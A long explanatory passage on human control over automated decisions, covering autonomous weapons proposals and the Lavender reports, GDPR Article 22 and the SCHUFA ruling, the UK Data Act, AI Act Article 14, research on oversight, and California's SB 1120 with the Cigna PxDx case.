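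These rules would be easier to check than "appropriate" judgement, but neither would clearly protect the surrendering tank crew, because the weapon searches for tanks, not people, and a tank is military by nature. The draft also banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The crew's protection might depend on how strictly states applied that ban.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

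In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini propose a middle way between a vague standard and a single rule for every weapon. They derive three roles for the human from the reasons for wanting one involved.

The human is a *fail-safe actor* who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. In tests, image classifiers have made errors that a person would easily notice, such as mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, it could still make a disastrous one that a soldier would have avoided.

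The human is also an *accountability attractor*, someone a court could hold criminally responsible. A war crime usually requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon attacks a hospital because of a strange perceptual error, the commander may say she could not have foreseen it, and the programmers may say they could not have tested every battlefield. If both are right, nobody is guilty of a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the suggestion that the state could pay compensation instead, because paying the victims does not condemn the act as criminal law does.

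Finally, the human is a *moral agency enactor*, who ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This role protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

These roles do not require the same amount of control everywhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and specify where each could be acceptable:

| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
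|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets planned in advance, or for people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems that attack only equipment |
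| L5 | A program selects and attacks within limits set beforehand | Never, unless the limits are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the targets |

States would write the exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. A weapon that circles for a long time, learns its behaviour or works in a swarm is harder to predict, so these features count in favour of L1 or L2. One version of the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, can circle for up to nine hours. If the risk of civilians coming close to the radar were 5% an hour, it would be about 37% over a nine-hour flight and 10% over a two-hour flight.

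The ban on L5 also affects weapons already in use. Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box", an area the operator marks out. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this a borderline case but would not exempt it, since the missile seems to choose the target. The Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. By contrast, several missiles fired at a line of tanks the operator has identified count as L1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

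Different weapons need different amounts of human judgement under both the model and the American directive, but the two differ on who decides how much is enough. Under the directive, the Pentagon decides, and can later change its decision. Under the model, the strict default applies until states agree on an exception, so a new type of weapon starts at L1 or L2. This makes it harder for a government to relax the rules alone, but states would struggle to agree on a list of exceptions to a treaty, since they could not agree in November to negotiate one.

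### An anti-missile gun and a strike in a city

An anti-missile gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx, fits the exception for L4. It defends the ship against incoming missiles, which have nobody on board, and an officer supervises it and can stop it. Suppose the ship's radar detects what appears to be a missile 6 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second. It would arrive in 20 seconds, which is too little time to discuss the decision but perhaps enough to notice that the object is a friendly aircraft. At three times that speed, the officer has less than seven seconds and may not have time to stop the gun. As with Goalkeeper, the more important decision is then whether to switch the gun to automatic.

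*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, an earlier report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, allowed L4 for the defence of any site or vehicle with people in it. Read literally, this would have covered a sentry gun that shot intruders outside a barracks. The 2021 version excludes such a gun by limiting L4 to attacks on equipment.

For a strike in a city, the level of human control required depends on whether humans have already identified the target. If planners have identified an enemy command post in an office block, humans have already made the targeting decision, so the model could allow L3, in which an officer confirms just before the attack that nothing important has changed. If families have moved into the basement overnight, she has to call off the strike or reconsider it. If the weapon instead circles the city looking for vehicles that might launch rockets, it is searching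 among civilians for targets that nobody has identified. A human must then choose each target at L1 or L2, so the attack cannot go ahead if the enemy jams the radio.

The exception for planned targets seems too generous for a city, because it sets no condition about civilians nearby. States could add one when writing the rule. The model also requires that officers receive understandable information, explanations of the weapon's choices and training in its limits. Without these, the officer checking the office block may approve a strike at the correct level while knowing nothing about the basement.

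### Twenty seconds for each target

The level of human control over a system can be a poor guide to how carefully a person reviews each target, as the Israeli army's Lavender system shows. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. They also said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. A sample had suggested that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

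At 20 seconds per name, an officer could process 180 names in an hour. If 10% were mistakes, 18 people would have been marked wrongly. Checking that each target was male would remove any women from the 18 but leave the men, including any who merely shared a fighter's name. One officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

The army denied this description. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and that its procedures required an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

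The two accounts agree that software combined information about people and that humans took part in selecting targets. They disagree about whether officers treated the software's results as a list of people to attack, and how thoroughly anyone checked those results. The testimony has some weight because it comes from several people describing their own work, but they were anonymous, and readers cannot tell how typical their units were. The Lieber Institute article repeats the figures of 20 seconds and 10% but adds no independent evidence. Approval records showing how long officers spent, what they opened and how many names they rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

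If the officers' account is accurate, their control was nominal, because they had the authority to reject a name but too little time and information to use it well. They also said their superiors had decided in advance that a strike on a low-ranking militant could kill up to 20 civilians. The superiors had therefore made the hardest moral judgement once, for a whole category of people, and the officer with 20 seconds was not expected to make it again.

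The same number of seconds may be enough for the officer on the warship, who only has to recognise an aircraft. An officer approving a strike on a person has to judge whether he is a fighter, who is with him, and whether killing him justifies killing them. Any minimum review time would therefore need to vary with what the officer has to judge. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, Lavender as the officers described it was at L3, which the model would not allow for such strikes in a crowded city. But an army could move to L2 by showing an officer three names and asking him to pick one, without giving him any more time or evidence.

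### Humans decide on nuclear use

The rule for nuclear weapons is simpler. When they met in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them, according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in a 2022 joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Neither statement is a treaty, and Russia did not join either one.

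This rule on nuclear weapons is easier for governments to accept than a rule on battlefield weapons because they give up little by agreeing to it. Nuclear decisions are extremely rare and already belong to a few senior leaders, whereas an anti-missile gun would be useless if a president had to approve each shot.

The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself. Software could classify radar signals, estimate the chance that an attack is real and rank the possible responses. A leader who accepted its first recommendation within minutes would still have made the decision. The 2022 wording covers some of this, because it mentions the actions that inform a decision. But it does not specify what human involvement means at that stage, so an officer who simply passes on the software's assessment would count as involved.

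Such advice could mislead even if the software rarely made mistakes. Suppose real attacks happen on average once in 1,000 years, and the software detects every one but also gives a false alarm every 10 years. Over 1,000 years it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. A leader who heard that the system had never missed an attack in testing might believe that an alarm was almost certainly real.

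In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He had no authority to launch a strike, so a rule requiring a human only for the final decision would not have required one in his job.

### Could a machine judge better?

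The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. People have a poor record of obeying them, he says, and machines do not act out of fear, anger or frustration. An army could program a robot to hold fire in doubtful cases, since it does not need to shoot first to protect itself. But Arkin also acknowledges "daunting problems", especially in distinguishing lawful targets from everyone else. His argument is about what future machines might do, so it does not support using a present-day weapon that cannot recognise a surrender.

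The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks that a careful commander can already avoid many of the dangers by using autonomous weapons only where the weapons can identify people it is permissible to attack. A commander who uses one elsewhere is responsible for the result. This resembles Wood's defence of weapons that operate off the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander would need an accurate picture of the battlefield and confidence that it will stay accurate. The commander may have both in a desert, but in a city a radar on a lorry can move next to a school while the weapon is in the air.

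A different objection would remain even if machines became more accurate than soldiers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that killing someone must be compatible with recognising them as a person, and that when a machine launches an attack, nobody has decided whether the target should live or die. Burri replies that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. But people chose to send the robot, and the dispute is about whether they showed respect. A difficulty for Sparrow is that an artillery crew may also kill people it never sees, and few would say those deaths were more dignified because a human fired the gun. His argument is stronger where a human could have considered the particular person and an army chose a machine instead.

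Autonomous weapons also pose dangers beyond the individual attack, even if they identify their targets perfectly. They may make wars easier to start by sparing an army's own soldiers, and weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than anyone could intervene.

The evidence does not show that current machines generally make these judgements better than trained soldiers, but an army could still benefit from machine judgement by having a person choose the target and allowing the machine only to block an attack. Suppose a soldier wrongly identifies 5 in 100 civilians as fighters and a machine wrongly identifies 2 in 100. If their mistakes are independent and an attack requires both to identify the target as a fighter, only 1 civilian in 1,000 would be at risk (0.05 × 0.02). This would work only if the soldier judged first. If he saw the machine's answer and accepted it, the risk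 would return to 2 in 100. The army would also let more fighters go. If the soldier recognises 90% of them and the machine 95%, both would identify about 86%, and commanders would have to decide before the mission whether the lower risk to civilians justified the added danger to their own troops.

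## European and British law on decisions made without a human

European and British data protection law depends first on whether a human took any real part in a decision about someone. If nobody did and the decision has serious effects, the law either forbids it or lets the person challenge it. This test is simpler than the question governments mostly dispute about weapons, which is how much human judgement an attack needs.

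Suppose Anna applies for a €10,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software gets a score for her from a credit agency, compares it with a cut-off that the directors approved last year, and refuses her within a minute, without any employee seeing her application.

### What "solely" means

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so Anna's case is a standard one.

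Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017, a token human review does not take a decision outside the rule. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects.

A solely automated decision can still be under human control. If the bank's directors understood what the score measures and whom their cut-off would exclude, they had prior control over Anna's refusal. Article 22 still gives her the same protection as someone refused by software whose criteria nobody at the bank has examined, because the legal test is whether a human considered the individual case. Human Rights Watch similarly wants humans to control individual attacks.

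### Three exceptions, and a human afterwards

Article 22 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that protects the person's rights, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let Anna obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in such decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

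With the right to human intervention, Anna has to notice the moral problem herself, after the decision, and persuade the bank to look again. In the design patterns for drones and surgical robots, either a human supervisor or the machine watches for moral decisions. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake. If 60 people ask for a review, 20 of whom were wrongly refused, even a perfect reviewer leaves 80 mistakes uncorrected.

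People also need to know enough to object. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. A company that considers these a trade secret must put its claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

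Uber received the largest Article 22 penalty so far for making decisions about drivers without a human. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a 2026 notice from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, Uber's software suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer reviews. Drivers with persistently low reviews lost their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. It called the fine "disproportionate" and said that people now take part in such decisions, according to Biçer (2026) in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*.

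### When a score is already the decision

If a bank employee nearly always follows a credit agency's score, the agency may already have made an automated decision. The Court of Justice reached this conclusion in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after Germany's main credit agency. Article 22 may therefore still apply even if Anna's bank puts an employee in charge of refusals.

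A lender refused credit to a consumer, called OQ in the court papers, on the basis of a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it calculated the score and to delete the data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. OQ sued after the data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take further action. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

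SCHUFA argued that it made no decision because the lender was free to ignore the score. The court considered three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The court then relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that lenders draw "strongly" on scores and that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. It concluded that the score significantly affected OQ, even though another company sent the refusal.

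The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision makes SCHUFA, which has the information, responsible for explaining it.

The ruling's weak point is that the same score can be a decision at one bank and advice at another. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for constitutional law, notes that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' account of how lenders behave. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". To tell whether its score counts as a decision, a credit agency would need to know how each lender uses it, and lenders may not disclose this. The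 case then went back to Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm.

The ruling's reasoning is still sound, because an employee who follows a score in almost all cases adds little judgement of their own. The ruling also stops a bank and an agency from each saying the other is responsible.

### The EU has not yet changed Article 22

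In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would have made it easier for Anna's bank to leave its employees out of the decision.

The member states' governments appear to have resisted these changes. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the position's main changes to the GDPR. Talks with the European Parliament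 begin only after it agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 applies until the two institutions pass a law changing it.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, made this change. The new articles define a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

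The definition is close to the one in the European guidelines, but a British bank may refuse Anna automatically without using any of the three European exceptions. It must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the British regulator describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removes the existing right for every decision that does not use sensitive data.

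The restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, even in part. If the bank's software took Anna's health into account, the bank would need her explicit consent to the use of all the personal data involved. Without that consent, the decision would have to serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The same section of the Act sets two other standards for human involvement. Police decisions come under similar rules, but only if they have an adverse effect. To protect an investigation or public safety, a force can act without telling the person or hearing their side, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Nominal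 control can therefore meet this standard, because it would be enough that an officer could have stopped the decision, even if they never looked at it.

If both houses of Parliament approve, ministers can also declare by regulation whether certain kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to accept or rule out five-second reviews.

### What the regulator counts as involvement

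The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, published detailed draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts. They should do this for every person, because spot checks leave some people without a review.

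Under this guidance, a human must also step in before the decision takes effect. Designing the software does not count, because it happens before anyone applies for a loan and cannot change a particular outcome. Typing in the applicant's details does not count either. Control at these earlier stages is never meaningful human involvement, however carefully people exercise it.

A human decision made in advance escapes the rules only if it leaves the machine nothing to judge. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the ICO considers that a human made the decision and the till only applied it. However, a lettings platform that predicts from someone's history whether they will be a risky tenant does make a decision. This resembles the distinction between a torpedo that carries out its crew's order and an unmanned vessel that decides what counts as a threat.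 Anna's refusal falls between the shop and the lettings platform, because the directors set a simple cut-off but a machine evaluated her to produce the score. That evaluation probably makes the refusal an automated decision.

The guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, still described it as "forthcoming" in November. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take that code into account, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

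### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the problem from the design of the system. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud, and so are those that select job applicants. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

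- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Another article obliges the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

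Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these abilities on each case. One trained employee with the power to reverse a refusal could watch the bank's lending software as a whole without opening Anna's file. The employee would be on the loop, but the directors' cut-off would still determine what happened to her.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a police drone matched the face of the man in the square to a suspect's, two officers would have to check the match before anyone stopped him. As with the soldier whose attacks a machine could block, the second check adds little if the second officer has already seen the first one's answer. EU or national law can lift the requirement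 for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the situations where a mistaken match does the most harm.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including lending and hiring. An amending law adopted on 29 June moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the duties take effect, Article 22 gives Anna more protection against an automatic refusal than Article 14 does.

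### One refusal under three laws

A bank in the EU will have to comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act, while one that operates only in Britain follows the British Act. The outcome for Anna depends on how the bank reaches its refusal:

| How the bank refuses her | GDPR, Article 22 | British Act | AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software applies a cut-off that directors understood and approved | Unlawful without an exception | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful if a trained person can oversee and override it | Indirect |
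| Software applies criteria it learned, which nobody has examined | Unlawful without an exception | Lawful with safeguards | Hard to satisfy, since an overseer must understand the system's limits | None |
| An employee confirms every refusal at a glance | Still solely automated | Still solely automated | May comply on paper if the employee could override it | Nominal, so no better than the software's own rules |
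| An employee studies her file and is free to lend | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | Consistent with Article 14 | Direct |

Both data protection laws give the same result for the first two rows, although directors who understood a cut-off have much more control than directors who never asked what the software had learned. Only the AI Act treats the two cases differently, and it does so indirectly. If Anna asks for a review and an employee properly reconsiders her case, the decision comes under direct human control. For people who do not ask, the only human control is whatever the bank built in beforehand.

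The SCHUFA judgment also qualifies the last row. If the employee reads the whole file but in practice lets the score determine the outcome, the credit agency may have made an automated decision about Anna before the employee opened the file.

### Whether a reviewer helps

All three laws treat a competent human as a protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and others required their involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that the research he reviewed gave no reason to expect people to provide this oversight. They often fail to recognise bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often do so wrongly. Oversight policies could then do harm by making a faulty system look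 safe enough to use and leaving the official who oversees it to take the blame.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Participants received recommendations from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, though their own prejudices still had an effect.

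In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Even an attentive loan officer may see that the software treats women worse and still accept its advice, because nobody has told her that correcting this is part of her job.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in the United States. Its 528 participants chose between job applicants in 1,526 scenarios. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The AI's recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor or unimportant.

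Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. The ICO examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools, and in *Meaningful human involvement* it reports that most of them thought their managers made the decisions. But managers with many applications concentrated on the high scores and were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, although a successful candidate in the same round may have had a careful human decision. Low-scoring candidates were therefore the least likely to get a second opinion, even though they needed it most.

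However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The experiments involved 2,854 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. The results suggest that some of what looks like excessive trust in machines is ordinary trust in advice, so a bank would face the same problem if a senior colleague made the recommendations.

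*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found still more encouraging results among staff who screened calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and other records, which gave them a basis for disagreeing that managers lack when they reject a candidate without reading the answers.

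Adding a human reviewer can also make decisions less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. For a bank with accurate software, adding a reviewer might therefore increase the number of wrong decisions. But most of these experiments measured accuracy or quality, so they do not address another reason for review, which is that a human should hear Anna's case out of respect for her.

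### Training, authority and proof

Supporters of human review can reply that these failures come from poor review conditions and that better conditions would fix them. They usually suggest training, which the AI Act relies on heavily. In the American hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. But the British manager's training had covered exactly the mistake the manager went on to make, and training does not give reviewers more time to check for mistakes.

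Reviewers must also be able to override a system and be confident that their employer will not punish them for it, the ICO advised in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If loan officers must justify every loan that the software would have refused, but never have to justify a refusal, they will soon learn to agree with the software. The bank could ask for a short justification for both loans and refusals, or judge officers by a sample of their decisions rather than by how often they depart from the software's score.

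The ICO also advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system. A high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer is careless, because the system may usually be right, but the bank can compare it with the system's known error rate. If 5% of the system's refusals are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen refusals contain no mistake is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰), so an officer who confirms all 100 has almost certainly missed a mistake.

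Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm, rather than on the people refused by it. Before using the system, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

A bank could produce part of this evidence with a simple trial. Suppose it gives its officers 200 refusals, 20 of which it knows are wrong. The officers reverse six of the wrong ones, a hit rate of 30%, but also reverse 18 of the 180 correct ones, so they make three times as many mistakes as they correct. Before the bank can call the trial a pass or a failure, it has to decide how to weigh a refusal that Anna did not deserve against a loan that another applicant cannot repay.

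Officers may take more care in such trials when they know that someone is testing them, and the bank must establish by other means which refusals were wrong. The bank could reduce the first problem by slipping a few known mistakes into the officers' ordinary work every month. Neither data protection law requires such a trial, and Article 14 does not set a share of errors that an overseer must catch. A bank can therefore comply with all three laws by having a qualified reviewer with the right powers, without finding out whether that reviewer would have noticed a mistake in Anna's file.

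## United States laws that reserve a decision for a human

Under European and British data protection law, a bank can choose which employee reviews a refusal. Some American states go further by naming the profession that must make a decision or listing what a machine may do. Even under these rules, a qualified person can still sign a decision without making it.

### A clinician decides what is medically necessary

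American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), insurers in California denied about a quarter of all claims in 2024, for medical or other reasons. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, governs refusals based on medical necessity.

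*California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may determine medical necessity. They must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

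AI may still sort requests, compare them with guidelines and recommend an answer. It must use information about the individual patient, not only group data, and it must not discriminate. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically and let regulators inspect it.

The law is less clear on whether software may approve care by itself. The ban mentions only denials, delays and changes, which suggests that approvals are allowed. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval could count as one. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats both rules without resolving the question.

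The law also helps trace responsibility. An insurer that refuses a request in writing must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Regulators can penalize each failure to comply.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), a Harvard commentary, notes that requiring an individual decision for each patient is in line with federal guidance for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people in the public Medicare programme. In 2025 Texas and Arizona passed laws similar to California's, and both are now in force. Texas bars automated systems from making refusals, even in part, while Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually. An Arkansas law has a similar effect without mentioning AI, because it requires a state-licensed physician to take part in refusals. In 2026 California extended the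 idea to treatment with a law that, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, reviewed some claims. Software compared each claim with a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses, and flagged mismatches. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

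Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

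Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not prevent care. Former employees contradicted the first two points. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases.

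According to the former employees, the people who wrote the list made the real decisions. They had prior control, and a list that matches tests with diagnoses can be a reasonable rule for most patients. But nobody judged whether the list suited van Terheyden, and the doctor who signed the refusal had only nominal control.

In May 2023, the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the system. ProPublica reported that her letter cited figures from another type of review, in which about 80% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. This suggests that many patients who didn't appeal would have won, though the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 80%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

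### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In its court papers, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It has also called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the first major ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in March 2025. The judge found that PxDx had never processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer testified that the company sends a special letter after each PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they had no evidence. People outside a company, even those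 ready to sue it, can seldom tell whether a human considered their case.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let the other plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of duty and unfair competition because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so nobody has yet ruled on whether the reviews were lawful.

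### Would the new wording have changed anything?

A licensed doctor signed each of Cigna's PxDx refusals, so a rule that only required a human in the loop would not have prevented them. Even before SB 1120, California had a stricter rule that barred any "individual" except a competent clinician from refusing a request for authorisation on medical grounds. The plaintiffs accuse Cigna of breaking that rule.

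The new wording removes several possible defences. An insurer could have argued that software is not an "individual", or that a claim for a test already done is not a request for authorisation. SB 1120 expressly covers reviews after treatment. It also applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so whether PxDx is an algorithm would matter much less. Most importantly, a doctor who never opens a file can hardly claim to have reviewed and considered the patient's history.

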